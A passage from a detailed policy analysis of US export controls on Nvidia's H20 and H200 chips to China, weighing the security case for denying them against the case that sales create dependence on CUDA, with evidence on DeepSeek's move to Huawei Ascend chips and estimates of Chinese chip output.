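Amodei's security argument concerns AI that is "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". He expected such systems to need millions of chips and most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He feared that if both the United States and China had them, China could direct more talent and money to military uses and combine these with its larger industrial base. If only the United States and its allies had them, he said, they might use AI to build still better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

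The July 2025 letter argues that the Chinese military would use the H20 and the models it runs for autonomous weapons, surveillance and battlefield decisions. It quotes the State Department as saying that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations, citing a Reuters report of a US official's remarks. In CFR's discussion of the H200 decision, senior fellow Michael Horowitz cites research showing that the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia chips.

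There is fairly strong evidence that the Chinese military wants these chips and that civilian firms do much of its AI work, but much less public evidence about which weapons or operations have benefited. American AI companies also have close ties to their country's military. CNAS notes that the Pentagon has contracts worth $800 million in total with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

Limiting the number of chips China can get can do little to prevent many military uses. An army may need only a few thousand chips to analyse satellite images or run an existing model, and Amodei wrote that he did not believe the controls were ever designed to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands. Denial could do more to limit uses that require far more computing power, such as training the most advanced models or running millions of AI agents for the armed forces and their suppliers.

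A lead measured in months is worth most if a conflict or a breakthrough comes soon. Horowitz argues that commercial competition in AI will be long but that military competition could peak earlier. He notes that many American military leaders believe Xi wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, though it is unclear whether Beijing intends to do so. Without a conflict or a self-reinforcing advance in AI within a few years, China would have time to match most of the capabilities that the controls had delayed.

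### Chips for American buyers

The July letter also argued that every H20 made for China used components and factory time that could have gone into chips for American developers. This objection would apply even if the Chinese buyer were harmless. The letter cited research suggesting that projected demand from American data centres would take 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030.

In March 2026 the Institute for Progress examined the same claim for the H200 and reached different conclusions about chips in stock and new chips. It found only weak evidence that selling chips from stock would deprive American buyers. Worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as customers turned to Blackwell.

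American companies still wanted H200s, however. The median price of renting one rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to $4.00 a year later. Chinese buyers were reportedly paying $27,000 a chip when online prices in the United States were about $30,000 to $34,000. Some American companies might have bought H200s at the Chinese price, although the largest customers may already have been getting discounts.

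The evidence on new production was strong, because making H200s uses scarce memory, factory capacity and packaging that newer chips also need. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly paused production to wait for Beijing's approval and moved the capacity to Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

The Institute for Progress estimated the loss from the memory that each chip needs. An H200 uses six stacks and a B200, an earlier Blackwell chip than the B300, uses eight stacks of the same kind:

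100,000 H200s × 6 ÷ 8 = 75,000 B200s

A B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H200 does 1,979 trillion. The 75,000 B200s would have about 1.7 times the computing power of the 100,000 H200s, so American customers would lose more than Chinese customers gained. This assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output and that nothing else limits B200 production.

The H200s sold by October 2026 probably did little to reduce the supply for American buyers, because Nvidia's stock of 700,000 from late 2025 could have covered those sales several times over. But making the 250,000 new chips probably used capacity that American customers wanted, whether or not the chips reached China. An exporter that makes chips for China and then cannot deliver them uses that capacity without earning the revenue from the sale.

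McGuire also warned that the sales could help Chinese cloud companies compete with American ones abroad. American rules keep licensed H200s inside China, but importing them could free Chinese-made chips for data centres elsewhere. He knew of no large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated, but he argued that a better supply of chips could change that.

These harms are hard to weigh against the revenue because nobody has a credible dollar value for a few months' lead in AI. The revenue was modest for Nvidia, but so was the added computing power. Low revenue alone does not make a small sale a bad decision, because a smaller sale also does less harm. Supporters of the lock-in case also expect a benefit that revenue does not measure.

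### How far Chinese models trailed in 2026

By late 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. Wang gave that range in November. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap could reach nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, described the American lead as growing to nine months, from between three and six.

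The gap had looked much smaller in the spring. Stanford's annual study of AI found that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. According to the website *US vs China*, the same study found a gap of 2.7 percentage points between the top models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023.

Both kinds of measurement can be right. Scores bunch together when several models do well on the same test, so a difference of a few points may represent many months of work. The website's figure also draws on Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the answer they prefer, and a model can write answers people like without being able to finish a long programming task. Brookings reports a clear American lead across many tests, including reasoning, coding and long tasks that a model does on its own. An estimate in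 months is easier to interpret, but it depends on which two models the analyst treats as equals.

None of these figures isolates the effect of chip controls. Parekh notes that in November 2026 American officials and companies moved against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, any of these measures could be responsible. The gap could also widen because Chinese developers have limited capital, or because American developers, who have more chips of their own regardless of Chinese supply, progress faster.

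A narrowing gap would be just as hard to interpret. Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited American chips, so a gap of three months might mean that the controls failed or that they prevented China from taking the lead. If the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, the rough calculation above gives a lag of about nine months, close to the late 2026 estimates. But distillation or a difference in researchers' skill could also produce a similar lag.

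The gap between the best models also doesn't measure how widely each country can use them. A Chinese developer might match an American model after eight months and still have too few chips to offer it to as many people or run as many copies. For this reason, Parrack considers the ninefold advantage in computing power more important than a lead of a few months.

The 2026 figures are especially weak evidence about the H200 because very few H200s had shipped by mid-July, and a developer needs months to install the chips, run experiments and train a model. For models released by November, Chinese developers mostly used older chips, including legally bought H800s and H20s, smuggled hardware, and computing power rented in other countries.

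## The case for selling: dependence on American hardware and software

Supporters of chip sales accept that an H200 gives its Chinese buyer more computing power. They argue that it also keeps the buyer's programmers working with American software, and that this matters more in the long run. They make three claims, often together:

- Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia's chips will keep writing software for them, and so stay dependent on an American supplier.
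- The models those developers publish will run best on American chips, so other countries will buy American chips too.
- Chinese revenue pays for American research, and every sale takes revenue away from Huawei.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, China might replace Nvidia's chips at home while Malaysia and Brazil kept buying them.

### How dependence on CUDA builds up

A GPU needs software to divide a calculation among thousands of processing units and to bring each unit the numbers it needs on time. CUDA lets programmers write that software in an extended form of C++, a common programming language. Making a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, fast is specialist work, because the programmer has to decide which numbers to hold in the chip's small internal memory and when to fetch the next ones. The best choices depend on the chip. A kernel tuned for an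 H100 may be slow on another Nvidia chip, and it will not run on a Huawei chip.

Dependence grows in steps:

1. Developers write kernels in CUDA because they have Nvidia chips.
2. Nvidia and outside programmers collect the best kernels in libraries, and later developers use these instead of writing their own.
3. Universities teach CUDA, companies hire people who know it, and online forums fill up with fixes for its common faults.
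4. A company that wants to change chips has to replace the kernels, check that the new ones give the same results and retrain its staff.
5. Developers who publish models tune them for Nvidia's chips, so users in other countries get the best performance by buying the same chips.

If Chinese developers can get only Huawei's Ascend chips, they will write kernels and libraries for those chips, which could make them dependent on Huawei in the same way. Huang says he fears this.

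Most AI developers use PyTorch, a free set of programming tools that began at Meta, and never write a kernel themselves. A PyTorch program contains general instructions, such as one to multiply two tables of numbers, and PyTorch passes each instruction to a library for whichever chip is installed. On an Nvidia chip that library is part of CUDA, while on an Ascend chip an add-on passes the instruction to CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Moving a simple program from Nvidia to Ascend may therefore require changing only a few lines.

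Switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's becomes difficult when Huawei's CANN software lacks an operation or performs it slowly, or when the developer has written custom kernels for extra speed, as leading developers often do. Switching therefore takes little work for a company running a standard model but a lot for one training a new model on thousands of chips.

### Who argued for sales

Before the July 2025 reversal, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the leading American chips should not go to China, but that overly strict limits elsewhere would leave Huawei "everywhere", according to Tom's Hardware. Huang was already arguing for sales to China too, saying that if American companies stayed out, Huawei would supply the Chinese market and everyone else's.

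Lutnick adopted Huang's version of the argument in a television interview on 15 July. He wanted to stay one step ahead of what China could build and to sell enough chips that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Quartz). A stack is hardware and the layers of software that run on it. Three days later, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, sent Lutnick a letter reminding him of his own statement to senators that the United States must stop China "using our tools to compete with us" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025).

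Sacks also defended the H20 sales on 15 July. He said they would deny Huawei part of the market and help the United States compete abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

The administration's AI Action Plan, published the following week, supports these sales less than its language about American technology suggests. The plan's text (ETO AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) calls for exporting the full American AI stack to countries willing to join an American alliance. It describes failing to meet their demand as an "unforced error" that would send them to rivals. The same chapter treats denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries as a matter of national security. CNAS (2025) read the plan as a shift from President Biden's emphasis on restriction to active promotion of American AI abroad, but the promotion was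 for allies and partners.

Huang gave his fullest account in April 2026 to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, who argued for denying China the chips. Huang said half the world's AI developers were in China and that the United States should not give them up. He argued that if they had to build on Chinese hardware, their openly published models would eventually run best on it, and the hardware would spread with the models to India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. He said American companies should have the best chips first and the most of them, and he did not ask for unlimited sales to China.

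Huang has a large financial interest in the outcome because Nvidia would earn the revenue from these sales. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, called him an "unreliable narrator", partly because of that interest. Some of Huang's figures need checking. For example, he told Patel that the United States had 100 times as much computing power as any other country, but the estimates given earlier put its lead over China at about seven to nine times.

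Huang was more cautious before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he repeated that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology, but he did not ask for permission to sell to China, and the principles he listed were compatible with opposing every sale there. He said that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

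### Moving models from Nvidia to Huawei

Patel's main evidence against lock-in was that Anthropic, an American company, runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's chips and Amazon's chips. Huang replied that moving models between chips takes a lot of work and that models tuned for Nvidia do not run better elsewhere. Both points can be true, since a company with Anthropic's engineers and computing bills can afford work that a small company cannot.

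The Chinese evidence differs for inference and training, and the move to Chinese chips is well advanced for inference. Engineers who tested Huawei's CloudMatrix384 system in 2025 reported about 1,940 tokens a second from each Ascend 910C running DeepSeek's R1, slightly more than the 1,850 that DeepSeek averaged on each H800 in its own service. Tuned tests usually produce higher speeds than a live service averages, so the chips were not necessarily equal, but R1 clearly ran well on hardware DeepSeek had not designed it for.

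DeepSeek has since done much of the porting itself. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its main software tools on 30 September 2026. These tools include DeepGEMM, which multiplies tables of numbers, and DeepEP, which moves data between chips. DeepSeek also added Ascend support to TileLang, a language for writing kernels at a more general level than CUDA. A compiler turns TileLang code into instructions for a particular chip, so programmers can reuse much of the code when the hardware changes.

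TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that in December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to customers on Ascend chips. Other companies can now reuse that code instead of writing their own. Huawei's chips are thus gaining shared libraries, which was the second step in CUDA's growth.

Training has been harder to move off Nvidia's chips. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed repeatedly even with help from Huawei's engineers, and returned to Nvidia's. A training run uses many chips for weeks, so an unstable link or a faulty kernel can waste far more work than it would in a chatbot, where the operator can repeat the request.

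The Shenzhen government said that by June 2026 a team led by Huawei had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, as James (2026) reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Post-training adjusts a model that has already learned from its main body of text, and usually takes much less computation. The cluster was also small. Patel put a 910C at a third to a half of an H200, so 1,000 of them would equal 330 to 500 H200s, a small fraction of what several large Chinese companies each had by that November. Feng (2026) reported at the time, in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, that Chinese chips were still struggling with training in general.

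A better test may come in 2027, when DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the report to *STAR Market Daily*, a Chinese financial newspaper that cited several industry sources. The plan could change, since DeepSeek has changed such a plan before.

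Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's software and hardware by 2028, or even 2027. If DeepSeek succeeds, one of China's best engineering teams will have moved its main training work off Nvidia about two years after its failed attempt. Switching takes substantial time and effort, but the barrier does not look permanent. A weaker company would take longer on its own, though it could start from the tools DeepSeek has published.

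### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

If Chinese developers depended heavily on CUDA, Nvidia should have kept most of its Chinese market while it could still sell there. Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of that market before the export controls, in an Associated Press interview quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). The research firm Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at 66% for 2024, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). Nvidia could legally sell the H20 in China throughout that year.

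The market-research firm IDC counted chips shipped in later periods. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reports that in 2025 Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of about 4 million AI cards in China, and Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from a year earlier to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

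| Period | Nvidia's share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | About 95% | Huang |
| 2024 | 66% | Bernstein |
| 2025 | 54% | Bernstein |
| 2025 | 55% | IDC |
| October 2025 | 0% | Huang |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | IDC |
| All of 2026, forecast in 2025 | 8% | Bernstein |

*Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) reported Huang's claim that Nvidia's share there had fallen to zero. That claim is hard to reconcile with IDC's figures unless the two describe different products. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million cards in the first half of 2025 and 1 million in the second. Yet Nvidia's licensed H20 sales from August 2025 to January 2026 came to about $60 million, enough for roughly 5,000 chips, and H200 shipments were still trivial in July 2026.

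Nearly all of the roughly 1.7 million Nvidia cards that IDC counted from July 2025 to June 2026 must therefore have been something else. They may have been weaker cards that needed no licence, chips that reached China without one, or both. *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the same data, notes that IDC did not list the products behind Nvidia's 34% market share or say whether they included the B200 and B300.

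The count also treats a small card and a top training chip as equal, which hides Nvidia's stronger hold on frontier training. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chips still dominated the training of China's most advanced models in July 2026, after domestic suppliers had passed half the market. Technopolis News reported in November that every leading Chinese model showed signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never licensed for China. Developers who go to that trouble strongly prefer Nvidia's products, whether for the software or just the speed.

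The fall in Nvidia's share is weak evidence of what Chinese developers would choose in an open market, because American rules removed Nvidia's best chips and Beijing discouraged purchases of the rest. It does show that CUDA could not protect Nvidia's position once governments intervened. The fall to 66% by 2024 is stronger evidence against lock-in because the H20 was on sale, although Nvidia had deliberately slowed that chip and the 95% figure is Huang's own.

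### Whether Beijing or developers decide

Lock-in works on the people who write software and choose hardware, but in China the government can overrule them. Sacks acknowledged this problem on 12 December 2025, four days after Trump approved sales of the H200. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). He thought China had understood the American strategy and wanted to make its own semiconductors. Lutnick had announced the strategy on television. Chinese leaders called his remark about addiction insulting, and it intensified their effort to move companies off foreign chips, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*.

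Supporters of sales can reply that developers' preferences still affect what Beijing allows. In July 2026 China prepared to let Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek receive a limited number of H200s. Li (2026), in *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*, treats this as evidence of CUDA's continuing influence. The exception suggests that China cannot easily replace Nvidia.

But such rationing suits Beijing better than Washington. The leading Chinese developers get American chips for the work that Chinese chips do worst, while the rest of the market stays reserved for Huawei and its domestic competitors. These sales strengthen China's top AI programmes without giving Nvidia the broad user base that lock-in requires.

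Developers can also use American chips while they prepare to stop using them. Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent products in China for years without preventing Chinese companies from catching up in electric cars and smartphones. Huang answered that a driver can change car brands in a day, whereas computing platforms are hard to replace. He cited x86, the instruction set of most PC and server processors, and Arm, the one used in nearly every phone.

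Huang is right that switching away from CUDA is harder than switching to another brand of car. The comparison with x86 is weaker, because customers stayed with x86 in large part because they had bought finished programs that they could not rewrite for another processor. An AI company usually has the source code for its own programs and can rewrite them. The buyers are also few and large, so each of the ten Chinese companies approved for the H200 could spread the cost of porting over tens of thousands of chips.

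Sales would probably still slow the shift to Chinese chips. Shan and Patel explain DeepSeek's work with Huawei as a trade, since DeepSeek needed computing power it could not buy and Huawei needed a leading developer to prove its chips. With plenty of H200s, DeepSeek's engineers would have had less reason to spend months on Huawei's Ascend chips. But the political pressure to build a wholly Chinese system would have remained, and DeepSeek had tried to train on Ascend even when it already owned many Nvidia chips.

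Patel also pressed Huang on an apparent contradiction. Huang had said that Nvidia would win in China because its chips were much better, and that withholding them was pointless because China had plenty of chips anyway. Huang answered that customers without a better choice take the one they have. That reconciles the two claims, but if Huawei's chips are an adequate but inferior substitute, withholding Nvidia's chips hinders Chinese developers and selling them helps those developers. Huang did not quite concede this. When Patel asked whether more computing power for China was a potential downside, Huang replied by describing the harm of losing the market.

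### Other countries and the 5G comparison

In its simple form, the claim about third countries is that a country that cannot buy American chips will buy Chinese ones. That is a reason to sell to Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, as the Action Plan proposed. It does not directly concern sales to China, but it is relevant to the remote-access rule of November 2026. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told Technopolis News that under the rule foreign data centres would have to certify that they served no Chinese customers or turn to other chipmakers.

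The more complicated form of the argument links the two markets through open models, which anyone can download and run. According to Huang, China publishes more of them than any other country. He told Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek came out on Huawei's chips first. A data-centre owner in Kenya who wanted to run the model with the least effort might then buy Huawei's Ascend chips.

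So far, support for Huawei's chips has not stopped models from running fast on Nvidia's. In 2026, the year DeepSeek published its tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, LMSYS's engineers got DeepSeek's V4-Pro to run fast on both Nvidia's H20 and its B300. When a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone can tune software for it, and Nvidia has thousands of programmers with a reason to do so. Patel made this point to Huang, who replied that AI involved more than tuning kernels but that Nvidia would do its best.

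Designers could fit a future model more closely to Huawei's hardware, for example by sizing its parts to suit the Ascend's memory or choosing a number format that Nvidia's chips handle poorly. That advantage would still have to outweigh the difference between the chips. Patel doubted that it could, because Chinese factories lack the most advanced manufacturing equipment and Nvidia's chips will keep improving. Huang said that most of Blackwell's gain over Hopper came from design and software, and little from better transistors. If so, Nvidia's design skills also give other countries a reason to keep buying from it, whatever happens in China.

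Huawei would also need spare chips to export. As long as Chinese customers want more chips than the factories can supply, every Ascend sold abroad leaves one fewer at home. The shortage could end within a few years, so Huang's warning is more plausible for 2030 than for 2026.

Nvidia and its supporters often compare AI chips with 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became the largest equipment maker. "America cannot repeat 5G and lose telecommunication leadership," Nvidia said in August 2025, as quoted in Windows Central's *NVIDIA and AMD will pay 15% for the right to sell* (2025). Sacks used the comparison to argue for sales to the Gulf states, according to Wccftech. Huang told Patel that policies like those Patel was defending had driven the American telecoms industry out of most of the world.

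The history does not support Huang's version. North America had lost its big makers of mobile networks by 2011, eight years before the United States imposed its main export restrictions on Huawei. Lucent merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, Canada's Nortel went bankrupt in 2009 and Motorola sold its network business to Nokia Siemens in 2011. Common explanations for their decline include the collapse of telecoms spending after 2000, several American operators' use of a mobile standard that most other countries did not adopt, and Huawei's low prices, which Chinese state banks supported with cheap loans to Huawei's customers.

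Sacks's use of the comparison is more convincing. Huawei won customers in developing countries with cheap, adequate equipment and generous financing, and it could try the same with AI chips. But the United States had no large maker of 5G radio equipment, while it has the dominant supplier of AI chips, Nvidia, which in 2026 could sell more chips than it could make.

5G also provides evidence that switching costs don't always stop a government from dropping a foreign supplier. Early 5G equipment had to work with a network's existing 4G equipment, so operators had good reason to stay with the same supplier. In 2020 the British government nevertheless ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, accepting an estimated cost of up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years. A government that considers dependence on a foreign supplier a security risk may pay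 to end it, and Beijing has the same reason to leave CUDA.

### Revenue and research

The claim about revenue is the easiest to put into numbers. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in the year to January 2025, about 10% of its revenue. If it spent the same share of its Chinese revenue, the $17.1 billion it reported that year would have paid for about $1.7 billion of research:

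$17.1 billion × 10% ≈ $1.7 billion

Huang has put the Chinese market for AI chips at $50 billion. If Nvidia captured all of it and spent a tenth of the revenue on research, that would fund $5 billion of research.

The assumption is generous, because Nvidia has plenty of money. In the same year it spent $34 billion buying back its own shares, more than two and a half times its research budget. It can fund any project it thinks worthwhile without Chinese sales, so extra revenue from China would probably go mostly to shareholders. Its licensed Hopper sales to China in 2026 were tiny compared with its total data-centre revenue. A smaller American chipmaker with less cash might depend more on Chinese customers.

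Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who worked for Sacks, argued that American exports reduce the revenue of companies like Huawei and so slow their technical progress, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Axios noted that this was inconsistent with the government taking a share of Nvidia's sales in China. If more revenue helps chip companies progress faster, the 15% payment and the later 25% tariff slow American companies.

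Huawei can probably withstand losing some chip sales. It spent about 180 billion yuan, or $25 billion, on research in 2024, nearly twice Nvidia's total, although that covered phones, networks and cars as well as chips. As long as Huawei sells every AI chip it can get made, imported H200s take little revenue from it. The effect could be larger for Chinese chip start-ups, which have no phone business to support them, or in later years if Chinese production outgrows demand.

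### What leverage dependence gives

Lutnick's remark implies that dependence would give the United States some power over China. The clearest form of that power is the ability to cut off supplies. Washington used it in April 2018, when it barred American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment that had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. The ban ended in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board.

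That leverage came from a willingness to stop selling. If the United States intends to supply chips to China indefinitely, Beijing has nothing to fear from depending on them, and Washington gains revenue and some influence over technical standards but no means of pressure. If Washington intends to cut supplies in a crisis, Beijing has strong reason to prepare for that. The H20 ban showed the danger by immediately ending sales of a chip that had been legal to export.

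The H20 may have helped American officials in the 2025 magnet talks, but they were offering to restore sales they had just stopped. The magnets also show how dependence can weaken when a supplier exploits it. China restricted exports that April, and within three months the Pentagon had agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, an American rare-earth producer, to build up domestic supply.

Cutting off chips would also take effect more slowly than cutting off most goods. Chips already in China would run for years, and CUDA programs would still work on them, though Nvidia could withhold updates and repairs. Developers who needed to enlarge their training runs every year would suffer first, while a bank using a finished model might hardly notice.

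At the rate of the quarter ending in October 2026, Nvidia would have sold China about 356,000 H200s a year, nearly equal to the output that CNAS expected from Chinese factories in 2026. If those sales then stopped, China would lose almost half of its new supply, which would hurt it. But sales on that scale would also nearly double the computing power China adds each year, which supporters of denial want to prevent.

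Selling China fewer Nvidia chips might be enough to keep researchers writing for CUDA, because a developer can experiment on a few thousand Nvidia chips and serve its customers on Huawei's. Smaller sales would erode the American lead less, but they would also leave Huawei with most of the inference market, where its chips already work well and where it can earn the money to improve them for training.

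## Whether export bans speed up China's own chipmaking

Revenue from inference chips helps Huawei only if it can use the money to make more chips or better ones. That depends on what limits Chinese production, and the two sides of the debate make different assumptions about this.

In the demand model, Chinese factories could make more AI chips than customers want to buy, so a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, money to invest, and users whose complaints help it improve its software. In the supply model, Huawei already sells every chip it can make, because manufacturing equipment, memory or the share of chips that work limits its output. A ban adds nothing to Huawei's sales and leaves China with fewer chips.

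Huang relies on the demand model when he says, in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, that Chinese competitors have become "giants". Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) argue for the supply model in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, published by SemiAnalysis, and trace the limit to memory.

### How an Ascend chip is made

Huawei designs its own Ascend chips. Design does not limit how many of them it sells, but its engineers have to work with the factories and memory it can get. The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology, including chip-design software. Since 2020, foreign factories that use American equipment have also needed a licence to make Huawei's designs.

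Huawei evaded the factory rule for a time. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through a shell company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the 910C, contains two.

Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. American and Dutch export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SMIC uses an older type that has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank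 wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

Defects matter more for large dies, because one flaw can ruin the whole piece. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield, or share of working chips, of 70%. If defects are equally common everywhere, the yields for a 910C die of 665 square millimetres and a die of 400 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's newer Ascend 950, would be:

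0.70^(665 ÷ 137) ≈ 18%

0.70^(400 ÷ 137) ≈ 35%

The smaller die would give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer, which is probably why it shrank the die even though this made the 950 slower on paper than the 910C. McGuire saw the slower speed as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make good chips at scale, which fits that explanation.

The equipment controls have gaps. ASML can still sell China an older machine that can make 7-nanometre chips, and Japan and the Netherlands often copy new American rules six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to stock up. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them to make millions of Ascend dies. Phone chips and other AI chips share the rest. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese rival, aimed to make half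 a million AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

The tightest limit has been high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Bureau of Industry and Security announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month, and Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. By Patel and colleagues' count, China acquired 13 million foreign stacks in all. At eight stacks a chip, that was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

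China's largest memory maker, CXMT, was only beginning to produce HBM. The SemiAnalysis researchers expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs if it had enough HBM for all its dies. They also noted that Chinese trade negotiators asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for TSMC's services or better printing machines.

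Huawei adapted by splitting the Ascend 950 into two products. The 950PR probably uses a relative of the memory in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. Its memory transfers 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the 910C's, so it is better suited to processing prompts than to generating answers. Huawei keeps the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has the same dies but transfers 4 terabytes a second.

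Packaging joins the dies and memory on a base of very fine wiring. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of packaging experience, and American controls do not cover many of the machines that align and bond dies. A packaging fault is still expensive because it wastes good dies and HBM. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend packages work.

The last step is assembling the chips into clusters. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for late 2026, would link up to 8,192, though distant chips would share connections that can become congested. SemiAnalysis believed that TSMC was making the network switches for Huawei's systems through shell companies, so stricter enforcement of the factory rule could slow this step too.

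Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers by September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The largest systems need so many chips that the roughly 320,000 950DT chips Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026 would fill only 39 full-size SuperPoDs.

### Estimates of Chinese output

The table compares estimates in chips and in H100-equivalents. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. Figures marked ≈ are conversions, counting a 910C as 0.8 of an H100, an older one-die 910B as 0.4 and a 950 as 0.5, in line with Epoch AI's totals. The Bloomberg figures come from RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*.

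| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, all of China | 2025 | 200,000 | – |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues, Huawei | 2025 | 805,000 | ≈580,000 |
| Epoch AI, Huawei | 2025 | 800,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues, Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | ≈200,000 to 240,000 |
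| Bloomberg, 910C only | 2026 | 600,000 | ≈480,000 |
| CNAS, all of China | 2026 | – | 390,000 |
| McGuire, Huawei, median case | 2026 | 1 million | ≈650,000 |
| McGuire, Huawei, high case | 2026 | 2 million | ≈1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, Huawei | 2026 | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Bloomberg also reported that Huawei might produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for at most 800,000 two-die chips. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025, but the firm's September 2025 analysis gives 805,000 for that year and a range close to his for 2026. The low official estimate for 2025 may leave out chips that Huawei assembled from its stock of TSMC dies.

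Memory explains most of the spread for 2026. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 1.5 million chips by where the memory comes from:

- 750,000 950PRs with slower memory
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are close to the SemiAnalysis forecast. Most of the difference between the forecast and Huawei's total comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models, and from foreign HBM that they had expected to run out sooner. The supply limit was therefore real but looser than they predicted, and Huawei got around it partly by making a less capable chip.

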